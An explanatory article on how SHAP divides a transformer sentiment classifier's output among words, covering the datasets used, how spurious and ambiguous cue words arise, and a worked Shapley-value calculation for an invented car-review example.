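# Using SHAP to find the words behind errors in transformer sentiment classifiers

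## What does a sentiment classifier do with words?

A sentiment classifier is a program that takes a text, such as a review, and labels the opinion it expresses, for example as "positive" or "negative". Many current classifiers are fine-tuned transformers, which are neural networks that first learn general patterns of language from a large body of text and then learn a specific task from labelled examples. When such a network mislabels a review, its developers usually want to know which words contributed most to the error. A common tool for this is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory to divide the model's output among the words of the input.

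A developer could instead prompt a large language model with descriptions of the labels. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared the two approaches on four standard datasets, two of them for sentiment. The fine-tuned models scored about as well as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Newer language models do better on harder labels. In *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), Gemini-3.5-Flash and GPT-5.2 clearly beat every fine-tuned model at naming emotions, but Gemini took 1.21 seconds per sentence, while the fine-tuned models took 0.001 to 0.004 seconds. The small model is still attractive for anyone with millions of reviews to sort. Its owner can also read its raw scores directly, which SHAP needs because it divides a numeric score among the words. Many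 commercial language models don't provide these scores.

### From text to label

The Hugging Face lesson *Behind the pipeline* traces the text "I hate this so much!" through a sentiment classifier. The classifier is DistilBERT, a smaller version of the transformer BERT, fine-tuned on sentences from film reviews.

First a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The example here has six tokens, one for each of the five words and one for the exclamation mark. The tokenizer adds a marker token at the start and another at the end, then replaces every token with an integer from a fixed vocabulary ("hate" is 5223). BERT's vocabulary has only 30,000 entries, so the tokenizer splits unusual words into pieces. "HuggingFace", in the lesson's other example, becomes two tokens, whose scores must be combined to get one score for the word.

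Next the model turns each integer into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. The word "hate" starts with the same vector in every text. Each layer then uses a mechanism called attention to recompute every token's vector, blending in information from the tokens on both sides. By the last layer, "hate" has different vectors in "I hate this" and "I hate to admit how good this is". This sensitivity to context is a strength of transformers, but it also means nobody can simply look up what a word contributed, because after several layers each vector contains information from the whole text.

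A final classification layer converts the result into one raw score per label. These scores are the logits. For "I hate this so much!" they are 4.1692 for negative and −3.3464 for positive. A function called softmax then turns logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(negative) = e^4.1692 / (e^4.1692 + e^−3.3464) ≈ 0.9995

The classifier outputs the label with the higher probability, in this case "negative".

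With two labels, the probability depends only on the gap between the logits, and it flattens out as the gap grows. Widening the gap from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but widening it from 7.5 to 8.5 raises it only from 0.9994 to 0.9998. So a developer who looks only at probabilities may think a word is decisive in one review and negligible in another, even though it shifts the logits by the same amount in both.

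### Where the weights come from

The model's weights, the numbers inside it, come from two rounds of training. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) set the pattern in *BERT*. In the first round, pre-training, they picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, replaced most of those with a placeholder token, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on either side. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence followed another. The text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, and it needed no human labels.

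Fine-tuning then adds the classification layer and trains the whole network on labelled examples. For two labels and vectors of 768 numbers, the new layer has 1,536 weights, compared with 110 million in the smaller version of BERT. Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour on a single specialised processor to fine-tune for any of their tasks. The placeholder token used to hide words in pre-training does not appear in fine-tuning, which matters for SHAP because it also works by hiding words.

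Each training example for a sentiment classifier is a text and its label. Nobody marks the words that justify the label, so the classifier learns to use whatever helps separate positive texts from negative ones. A cue word is a word whose presence pushes the classifier towards one label. "Great" is a reasonable cue word, but the name of a popular character could also become one if most of the training reviews that mention him are favourable.

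### The usual test beds

Researchers test sentiment classifiers on a few public datasets, and each dataset's label definitions limit what a classifier can learn from it.

The DistilBERT model in the example above was trained on SST-2. *GLUE* (2018), a collection of nine language tasks, uses SST-2 as its sentiment task. Each input is a sentence from a film review, and the label is positive or negative. The original Stanford annotations had five levels, from strong negative to strong positive. *Assessing State-of-the-Art Sentiment Models on State-of-the-Art Sentiment Datasets* (2017) explains that the two-label version merges the strong and mild levels of each sentiment and drops the neutral sentences.

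For *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) built the IMDB dataset from 50,000 whole film reviews, half positive and half negative. They labelled reviews with a score of 4 or less out of 10 as negative and those with 7 or more as positive, and left out the rest. They put different films in the training and test halves so that a model could not do well on the test by memorising character names or plot terms.

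Yelp reviews cover local businesses such as restaurants. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) introduced two Yelp datasets, one labeled with all five star ratings and the other with two labels and 560,000 training reviews. The two-label version counts one or two stars as negative and three or more as positive, so many lukewarm reviews must be labeled positive.

All three give one label to the whole text, but many reviews express more than one opinion. In *SemEval-2014 Task 4*, written for one of a series of research competitions, Pontiki, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2014) released 3,841 sentences from restaurant reviews and 3,845 from laptop reviews, with a separate label for each aspect that a sentence names, such as a dish or a hard disk. The restaurant sentences also have labels for broad categories such as food, service and price. Each label is positive,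 negative, neutral or "conflict", which means the aspect gets both praise and blame. SemEval's *Task Description* gives the example "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great", which is negative about the fajitas and positive about the salads. BERT accepts pairs of texts, so a developer can feed in the sentence together with the name of the aspect. The word "hated" should then determine the label for the fajitas without affecting the label for the salads.

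### What an error is, and what accuracy leaves out

The classifier makes an error when its label differs from the human one. A false positive is a negative review that it labels positive, and a false negative is the reverse. A classifier with only two labels also has to label neutral text, such as "The company is Australian", positive or negative. Unless it gives each label a probability near one half, it treats a fact as an opinion.

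The human label can also be wrong. When an annotator rechecked older polarity labels for the SemEval restaurant categories, Pontiki and colleagues measured 87% agreement. In the laptop reviews, annotators could not tell whether the writer of a phrase such as "12.44 seconds boot time" was pleased, annoyed or just reporting. Any list of errors will include some that come from the label rather than from a word in the text.

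Developers usually summarise performance as accuracy, the share of texts that get the right label. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed how much this measure can leave out. They tested two models fine-tuned on SST-2, BERT (92.7% accuracy) and its relative RoBERTa (94.8%), on batches of simple sentences, each designed for one ability. They counted a prediction as neutral when the probability of "positive" fell between one third and two thirds.

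| Test sentences | BERT, failure rate | RoBERTa, failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with a clear opinion word ("I despised that aircraft") | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Short and neutral ("That is a private aircraft") | 94.6% | 81.8% |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 84.8% | 7.2% |

The neutral row is a little unfair, since SST-2 contains no neutral sentences for the models to learn from. The last row is harder to excuse. Two models about two points apart in accuracy differ by almost 78 points on one ordinary construction, and a developer who saw only the accuracy figures would not know about it.

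Sorting the errors by type helps a developer somewhat more, but it doesn't identify the words that caused them. In *From TF-IDF to Transformers*, Shanto, Yadav and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on IMDB and reached 93.02% accuracy, which leaves about 1,750 mistakes on 25,000 test reviews. Across all the models they trained, they reported error rates of 18.9% for sarcastic reviews and 16.8% for those with complex negation, against 7.9% for standard ones. One phrase that repeatedly produced errors was "Just what I needed, another terribly written superhero movie". Its error type is consistent with at least two explanations. "Just what I needed" may have outweighed "terribly", or "superhero" may have pushed the prediction towards positive because most training reviews of superhero films were favourable.

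### A score for each word

An attribution is a number that measures how much an input word contributed to the model's output. If the output is the score for "positive", a word with a positive attribution raised that score and one with a negative attribution lowered it. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) computed attributions for a DistilBERT model trained on SST-2. A method called integrated gradients gave high scores to "wonderful" and "engaging" in one favourable review. SHAP produces the same kind of score by hiding different combinations of words and recording how the output changes.

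When a classifier mislabels a text, SHAP scores can seem to show which word caused the error, but they may not fully explain it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of harmful-content detection that shares its main title with the work of Ribeiro and colleagues, examined harmless comments that a classifier had flagged as toxic. In some of them, SHAP singled out one swear word or political term that was inoffensive in context.

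Whether the developer should trust an attribution depends on the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) made central to the subject. Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model actually used. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the highlighted words with the words that human annotators picked. An attribution can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the more convincing highlights coincide with correct answers, even though none of the highlights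 would accurately explain the model's behaviour.

Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse in practice. Kancharla judged faithfulness by checking whether the highlighted tokens "plausibly influence" the prediction, which Jacovi and Goldberg would call a test of plausibility. They argue that human judgement should have no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell what the model had used would not need the explanation. That leaves indirect tests, such as deleting the top-scoring words to see whether the prediction changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as "an open validation problem".

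Plausibility is an especially poor guide for finding errors. A person asked to mark the important words in a negative review marks the ones that make it negative. If the classifier called the review positive, something else probably caused that decision, and a faithful attribution may well highlight a word that no sensible reader would choose.

Some sentences have no word that obviously expresses their sentiment. Sentiment is explicit when an opinion word expresses it, as in "great food", and implicit when it has to be inferred from facts, events or tone. *Learning Implicit Sentiment in Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis with Supervised Contrastive Pre-Training* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The waiter poured water on my hand and walked away", which reads as a complaint although none of its words is negative on its own. The other text in the Hugging Face lesson, "I've been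 waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life", has no opinion word either, yet DistilBERT gives it a 96% probability of being positive. SHAP will still divide a score among the words of such a sentence, just as it does for "great food".

A developer with a misclassified review and a score for each word needs to work out which word, if any, caused the error. There may be no such word, because the review may be mislabeled or its meaning may depend on how the words combine, as in the sentence about the waiter.

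## Why can a cue word mislead the classifier?

A cue word often misleads the classifier because its correlation with a sentiment held in the training reviews but fails in the new text. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the word "performances". In the paper's miniature training set, the word appears only in praise, such as "The performances were excellent", so a classifier may label "lackluster performances" positive.

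### How a correlation becomes a cue

The mechanism is easiest to see in a simple classifier that gives each word one weight regardless of context, adds up the weights of the words in a review and converts the total into a probability of "positive". During training, each review changes the weights of its words in proportion to y − p, where y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, and p is the predicted probability. If a word appears in 100 reviews, 80 of them positive, and the classifier initially predicts 0.5 for each, the total change to the word's weight is proportional to 80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = 30, so the weight rises. The changes cancel out once the predictions for those 100 reviews average 0.8.

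This calculation doesn't distinguish the word that expresses the opinion from the words around it. If "excellent" is already enough to predict a label, y − p is close to zero and the neighbouring words gain little weight. But neutral words can still gain weight from reviews where the obvious opinion words aren't enough to predict the label. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a classifier of this kind on sentences from film reviews. The opinion words "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" got large positive weights, but so did "animated" and "spielberg". "Seagal", the surname of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, got a more negative weight than "failure".

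A transformer has no fixed weight for each word, so it has to learn the correlation between a cue word and a label through its word vectors. Chew and colleagues filtered a set of Amazon reviews until every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" in the vector space included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed", while "book" had moved close to "perfect" and "remarkable". The neighbours of "film", which was not used in the filtering, kept about the same polarity. On ordinary reviews containing "book" or "movie", the model's accuracy was 53.3%, little better than guessing, compared with 95.6% for a model trained on unfiltered reviews. Real correlations are seldom perfect, but the vectors also shifted, though less sharply,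 when the correlation held in 80% or 90% of cases.

Some of these correlations arise by chance, because many words will correlate with a label by accident when the vocabulary is large and the dataset finite (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021, *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*). If a neutral word appears in six reviews, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all six have the same label. Among 3,200 such words, about 100 would look like perfect cues.

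An ordinary test set rarely exposes the problem because it comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same correlations. Wang and Culotta therefore split their test sentences into a majority group, where the cue helps (positive sentences with "spielberg"), and a minority group, where it misleads (negative sentences with "spielberg"). The majority group was larger, so a cue could raise overall accuracy while causing errors in the minority group. A developer reading a list of errors sees mostly sentences from the minority group and may not realise how often the same cue helped.

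### Which correlations are spurious?

Researchers usually call a correlation spurious if it is useful in the training data but unreliable in general. They disagree about which words fit this definition, and "amazing" is the standard test case.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Negation, metaphor or sarcasm can cancel the praise in "amazing", so a competent reader judges sentiment from how the words combine. If "amazing" still predicts the label in a dataset, that is because reviewers tend to use it in praise, which reveals little about how well a machine understands language. Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means that p(positive | word) = 0.5 for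 every word.

Real datasets depart from this ideal, and Gardner and colleagues model the departure as selective rejection. For example, someone might draw reviews from a perfectly balanced pool but discard a fraction r of the negative ones that contain "amazing". Among the remaining reviews with that word, the share that are positive is then 1/(2 − r), or 0.8 when r = 0.75. Collecting more reviews in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but doesn't bring the share back to 0.5.

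The model leads to a statistical test for each word:

z = (p̂ − p0) / sqrt(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label in question, and p0 is the share one would expect if the word carried no information. For a word found in 100 training reviews, 80 of them positive, with p0 = 0.5:

z = (0.8 − 0.5) / sqrt(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.3/0.05 = 6

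The observed share is six standard errors above the expected one. The threshold for significance has to account for the number of words tested, because at a level of 0.01, a vocabulary of 28,000 uninformative words would produce about 280 false alarms. Gardner and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.01 by the number of words and so raises the threshold to about z = 5. The word in the example passes. A word with 8 positive reviews out of 10 has the same share but fails, because its z is only 1.9. Fine-tuning doesn't apply this correction, so the classifier may still learn from the rarer word.

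A high z is evidence that a correlation exists, but it doesn't measure how strong the correlation is. A word with 5,300 positive reviews out of 10,000 also has a z of 6, though it would be a weak predictor of any one review's label. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, the two highest-scoring words for the "neither" label were "for" and "to".

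Gardner and colleagues also checked whether models pick up these correlations. They fed single words to a version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. The average probability of the label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-z words. For a model trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2.2 points. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the experiment shows that the model associates these words with a label, but not how much they matter inside a sentence.

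On this view, the correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews is an artifact of the data, even if it looks sensible. Gardner and colleagues accept that using the correlation helps if the goal is just to classify film reviews accurately, but they object to treating the resulting accuracy as evidence of understanding. A company that sorts reviews would have good reason to worry if its classifier ignored "amazing".

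Wang and Culotta make a narrower distinction that suits such a company better. They call the link between a word and a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in choosing the label. "Amazing" meets this definition, as does their own example "wonderful", but "spielberg" does not. In one of their pairs of similar sentences, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence and "it's rare to see a movie that" from a negative one, so the choice of "refreshing" seems to matter. In another pair, changing "spielberg" to "kevin" in "under the direction of spielberg" leaves the label positive.

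People find this distinction fairly easy to apply. Two annotators agreed on 96% of the words and disagreed mainly over slang and abbreviations. They marked 90 of 264 strongly correlated words from film reviews as spurious, and 119 of 219 from Kindle book reviews. By this count, a third to a half of a simple classifier's strongest cues do not express the reviewer's opinion. The scheme's weakness is that it gives each word one label for the whole dataset, even if the word is decisive in one review and irrelevant in another.

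In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replied to Gardner and colleagues. Suppose the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with positive labels. Other reviewers might well dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the label unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein therefore calls a word informative if it correlates with the label, and calls the label invariant to a word if changing that word would not change the label. The cues to remove are words like "pizza", which are informative even though the label is invariant to them.

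A toy model makes this precise. Each sentence has a target (pizza or sushi), a linking phrase ("was" or "wasn't") and a description ("delicious" or "disappointing"). A number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly pizza goes with praise and sushi with complaint, which gives:

P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2

With α = 0.6, 80% of the pizza sentences are positive, and 100 of them give z = 6 again. But swapping pizza for sushi never changes a label in this model. Among customers with different tastes, α could be negative, and the cue would then suggest the wrong label.

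"Delicious", by contrast, is uninformative only if reviewers write "wasn't delicious" as often as "was delicious". If one sentence in ten contains a negation, whatever its sentiment, then nine in ten sentences with "delicious" are positive. For all three parts of the sentence to be uninformative, α must be zero and half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones must contain a negation. Ordinary reviews don't meet these conditions, so nearly every word will show some correlation with sentiment. Even in a language that met them, deleting "wasn't" would reverse the label. Eisenstein concludes that counting words cannot identify the harmful cues, because identifying them requires knowing what the sentiment depends on.

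Words such as "not" remain awkward because they affect the label without expressing sentiment. Eisenstein admits that neither informativeness nor invariance distinguishes them from adjectives. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, deal with them by measuring two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another fitting word replaced the original. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into a text with a different label would change that text's label to the original one. "Spielberg" is low on both, since "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive with another director's name. "Not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, because removing it can reverse a sentence's label, while adding it doesn't reliably make a sentence negative.

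Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as one minus its average sufficiency, and concede that this arguably makes every word in a language somewhat spurious. Gardner and colleagues take a similar position, but the practical advice is different. A classifier should ignore "Spielberg" but use "not" together with the words it applies to, and it should also use "amazing" in context. Even a name can occasionally decide the label, as in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

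A cue word is a spurious cue in a text if it is linked to a label in the training data but does not decide the sentiment of that text. For example, "amazing" is a spurious cue in "How did they waste such an amazing cast?" but a sound one in "an amazing film". A developer examining errors therefore has to read the review to judge whether the word is spurious there, but doesn't have to settle whether it is spurious in general.

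### How a cue becomes ambiguous

Ambiguous cues can mislead the classifier because their polarity changes with the sense of the word, the domain, the target of the opinion or the writer's tone. Wang and Culotta illustrate a change of sense with "joke", which is positive when it describes a person who tells funny jokes but negative in "This movie is a joke." A classifier trained mostly on one sense may apply its polarity to the other.

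A cue word's sentiment can also depend on the domain. Turney observed in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002) that "unpredictable" is a criticism of a car's steering but may be praise for a film's plot. His system scored two-word phrases by how often they appeared on the web near "excellent" and near "poor", then averaged the scores over a review. It classified 84% of car reviews correctly but only 66% of film reviews. In a five-star review of *The Matrix* that it misclassified, it scored "more evil" as strongly negative, although the reviewer had used the phrase to praise the villain. Turney suspected that film reviews are harder because they describe the film's events as well as its quality, and a good film can contain horrible events. A transformer can use more context than two words, but one fine-tuned only on film reviews could still learn to treat "unpredictable" as praise, even when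 it describes steering.

In *Causal Intervention Improves Implicit Sentiment Analysis*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) describe four kinds of confounding word, meaning a word that draws the classifier towards the wrong sentiment. Their examples come from restaurant and laptop reviews in the SemEval datasets. BERT received each sentence with the aspect to judge, and misclassified the sentiment towards that aspect every time.

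| Kind of confounding word | Review | Aspect | Human label | BERT's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-aspect | "The food was definitely good", but not worth the price | price | negative | positive |
| Inter-clause | "A little concerned about the touch pad", but it worked fine | touch pad | positive | negative |
| Rhetoric | How can they "hope to stay in business with service like this?" | service | negative | positive |
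| Dynamic neutral | "The steak melted in my mouth" | steak | positive | negative |

An inter-aspect confounding word expresses an opinion about something else in the same sentence. "Good" describes the food, and BERT seems to have applied it to the price. Wang and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they tested BERT on sentences edited to give the other aspects the opposite sentiment from the target. The correct answer for the target stayed the same, but accuracy was 57.0% on restaurants and 51.1% on laptops, compared with 85.1% and 77.9% on the ordinary test sets. The edits may not explain the whole gap, because the edited sentences all mention several aspects and may have been harder to begin with.

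Another of their examples shows how easy it is to blame the wrong word. A reviewer gave up on "all the fancy finger swipes" and attached a mouse. The human label for the mouse was neutral, but BERT predicted negative. Wang and colleagues name "fancy" as the confounding word, but "fancy" is usually mild praise, so it is an odd explanation for a negative prediction. "Gave up" seems at least as likely to be the cause.

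An inter-clause confounding word appears in a clause that the rest of the sentence overrides. The laptop owner's concern about the touch pad came from reading other reviews, and after "but" the owner describes what happened when they used it. Both clauses are about the touch pad, so knowing which aspect a word describes doesn't help. The classifier has to give the later clause more weight.

Rhetorical language can reverse a word's usual polarity or express an opinion without any opinion word. "Hope" is normally a cheerful word, but the diner's question means that the restaurant has none. *Thumbs up?*, another 2002 study, by Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, quotes "How could anyone sit through this movie?", which contains no obviously negative word. Because of sentences like this, the study found that question marks were a useful sign of a negative film review. Two graduate students each listed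 words they expected to reveal sentiment, and counting those words classified 58% and 64% of reviews correctly. A list of similar length that the researchers made after looking at word counts reached 69%, and it included "?", "!" and "still". The comparison is a little unfair because the counts included the test reviews, but it suggests that people would not think of some useful cues. A question mark can still mislead a classifier when the question is sincere.

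A dynamic neutral word has no fixed polarity but acquires one from unbalanced training data. Wang and colleagues found that 83.33% of the aspects in sentences with "melted" had negative labels, and they blame this imbalance for the error about the steak. They don't report the number of cases. It could be five out of six, in which case z would be only 1.6, well within the range of chance. At the same share, the word would need to occur with about 56 aspects for z to reach the threshold of 5. The classifier may therefore have learned from a coincidence that is not statistically significant.

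These are plausible after-the-fact explanations of individual errors. Wang and colleagues trained a second model to rely less on such words, and it classified all four reviews in the table correctly, but they did not change "hope" or "melted" alone to see whether BERT's prediction would change. Not every error fits this pattern, either. Both models labelled "15% gratuity automatically added to the bill" positive, which the researchers attributed to missing knowledge about gratuities.

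### Cues in ordinary reviews

"Spielberg" is the best-known natural example of a spurious cue. Chew and colleagues found that 92% of the SST-2 examples containing the name were labelled positive. Before fine-tuning, the words nearest to "spielberg" were mostly similar-looking names, such as "goldberg" and "zimmerman". After fine-tuning on the unfiltered data, they included "exquisite", "remarkable" and "lasting". The name's vector had moved towards words of praise, but we can't tell from this how many reviews the classifier gets wrong as a result. Wang and Culotta warn that if Spielberg makes a bad film, the classifier may label its reviews positive because they mention him.

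"Love" is less clear-cut, since it often expresses approval. In *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, Frees and Pollack (2025) found that IMDB reviews containing the word have an 18.4% higher chance of being positive. They then trained a network to estimate how much the word itself changes that chance when the rest of the review stays the same, and got an average of only 2.9%. Their samples suggest the effect is smaller because "love" also appears in plot summaries ("falls in love"), in the title *Love Actually* and in praise for a different film ("I loved the original Boogeyman"). One negative review mentions "the girl he loves" just before calling someone an awful actor.

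The 2.9% figure is rough because the method needs closely matched reviews with and without the word, and long reviews rarely match that well. To create the missing comparisons, Frees and Pollack put "love" at the front of reviews that lacked it. This produces text nobody would write, and it may make the word's effect look weaker than it is in a real sentence. In tests on artificial effects of known size, the version of the method they later applied to "love" was off by an average of 20% to 28% of the true effect. Errors of that size are too small to explain the gap between 2.9% and 18.4%, though the artificial tests can't rule out a larger error on real text. Much of the correlation probably comes from other words that tend to appear with "love".

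When a dataset's labels come from reviewers' scores, as in IMDB, a classifier can predict the label from a numeric rating in the review, such as "3 out of 10", without using the rest of the text. Pang and colleagues also took their labels from reviewers' ratings, but they removed the ratings from the text before training, so their results don't show how heavily a classifier would have relied on them. Unlike "Spielberg", a rating does state the reviewer's verdict, but it becomes a spurious cue when it belongs to another film, as in "I gave the first one 3 out of 10, but this is a triumph".

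The number alone is also ambiguous. "3" is a bad score out of 10, a good one out of 4 and not a score in "3 hours long". The sentiment of "3 out of 10" depends on both numbers, so neither token has a fixed sentiment of its own.

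## How does SHAP divide a prediction among words?

SHAP treats the words of a text as players in a game and gives each word the average change in the classifier's output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words. It averages because a word's effect can depend on which words are already present.

### Words as players

In cooperative game theory, a group of players earns a payoff together and has to divide it. Any subset of the players is a coalition, and the game specifies what each coalition would earn by itself. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the whole group's payoff, and a player's share under this rule is called the Shapley value. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) used Shapley values to explain single predictions by classifiers in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced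 the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing attribution methods had the same additive form and proposed Shapley values as the standard for all of them.

For a sentiment classifier, the players are the words of one text. A coalition S is the set of words left visible while a mask hides the rest, and its payoff v(S) is the model's output for the partly hidden text. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a documentation page for the Shapley-value library shapiq, sets up this game for DistilBERT by replacing each hidden word with a placeholder token. Another option is to delete the hidden words, and the choice affects the scores.

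The payoff must be a single number. The code on the *text plot* page of the SHAP library's documentation uses log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "positive". With two labels, this equals the raw score for "positive" minus the raw score for "negative". This number is usually called the logit for "positive" too. The classifier labels the text positive when the number is above zero.

In this invented example, a classifier trained on film reviews receives the sentence "steering feels unpredictable" from a car review. Its logits for the eight possible coalitions are as follows.

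| Visible words | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| steering | −0.2 |
| feels | 0 |
| unpredictable | 1.8 |
| steering, feels | −0.2 |
| steering, unpredictable | 1.0 |
| feels, unpredictable | 1.8 |
| all three | 1.0 |

The full sentence has a logit of 1.0, or a 73% probability of "positive", so the classifier mistakes a complaint for praise. "Unpredictable" is the likely cause, but its effect in the table depends on which other words are visible. It adds 1.8 to the logit when no other word is visible and 1.2 when "steering" is, since 1.0 − (−0.2) = 1.2. These differences are the word's marginal contributions, and the Shapley value is an average of them.

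### Averaging over joining orders

To take the average, start with every word hidden and reveal the words one at a time. Each word gets credit for the change in the logit when it appears. The words keep their places in the sentence throughout, and only the order of revealing them varies. Three words have six possible orders:

| Order of joining | steering | feels | unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
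| steering, feels, unpredictable | −0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| steering, unpredictable, feels | −0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| feels, steering, unpredictable | −0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| feels, unpredictable, steering | −0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| unpredictable, steering, feels | −0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| unpredictable, feels, steering | −0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| **Average** | **−0.5** | **0** | **1.5** |

Many orders repeat the same comparison, so the usual formula goes through coalitions instead. For a word i in a text of n words,

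φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't contain i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of words in S. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first bracket is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the words of S come before i. The words of S can be ordered in |S|! ways, the words after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, and all n words in n! ways.

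For "unpredictable", the empty coalition has a weight of 0! × 2!/3! = 1/3. "Steering" alone and "feels" alone each have a weight of 1! × 1!/3! = 1/6, and the two together have 2! × 0!/3! = 1/3. The calculation is then:

φ(unpredictable) = 1/3 × 1.8 + 1/6 × 1.2 + 1/6 × 1.8 + 1/3 × 1.2 = 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.5

A word is equally likely to join at any position, so each coalition size gets the same total weight, which is 1/n for a review of n words. In a 20-word review, the single coalition of all 19 other words has a weight of 1/20, while any particular coalition of ten words has a weight of about one in 1.8 million. Such a review has more than a million coalitions, so software usually estimates SHAP values from a sample of them.

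### Reading the scores

In the example, the scores are −0.5 for "steering", 0 for "feels" and +1.5 for "unpredictable", and they add up to the sentence's logit of 1.0. The sign shows which way a word moved the output on average. "Steering" moved it toward the correct, negative label, but not enough to offset "unpredictable". In a false positive like this, the words with large positive scores are the ones to look at first.

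The values add up in the same way for a real model. For "I really loved this amazing film", shapiq estimates 0.156 for "amazing", 0.147 for "loved", 0.137 for "really", 0.043 for "I", 0.008 for "film" and −0.019 for "this". Their sum, 0.472, is the model's score for the full sentence minus its score for the fully masked sentence.

That subtraction matters because the model's output for a fully masked text, v(none), is not necessarily neutral. This output is the base value, and the scores add up only to the difference between it and the final output. In one film review from SHAP's documentation, the base value is −2.17, so DistilBERT gives the review only about a 10% probability of being positive when all its words are masked. The scores add up to 5.80 and bring the logit to 3.63. If they had added up to 2, the review would still have been classified as negative, even though its words had,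 on balance, raised the logit. The base value can differ between texts; for another review on the same page, it is −0.72.

The scores also depend on which output one explains. If the payoff in the car example is the probability of "positive" instead of the logit, "unpredictable" gets +0.32 and "steering" gets −0.09, and together they take the probability from 0.50 to 0.73. The interpretation here is the same as with the logit, but in other cases the choice of output can change it. Kumar and Chandran (2021) studied two simple statistical classifiers in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* and found that explanations of the probability, the log-odds and the yes-or-no decision could differ in the sign of a score and in which feature mattered most.

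### Why this rule?

There are many ways to divide 1.0 among three words. Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values by listing three properties that a good division should have.

- **Local accuracy:** the base value plus all the scores equals the model's output for the full input.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the original input gets a score of zero. This has little effect when the players are the words of the text, since all of them are present.
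- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a word's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, the word's score does not fall.

Consistency helps a developer compare scores before and after retraining a classifier. If "unpredictable" now adds less to the logit in every coalition, its score can't have gone up. If its contribution falls in some coalitions and rises in others, consistency doesn't determine which way the score will move.

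Lundberg and Lee's central theorem is that only one additive method has all three properties, and that its scores are the Shapley values. They rely on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young, which also requires symmetry, meaning that two players who contribute the same amount to every coalition get the same share. They listed symmetry as an assumption in their earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), but dropped it in 2017, arguing that consistency implies it.

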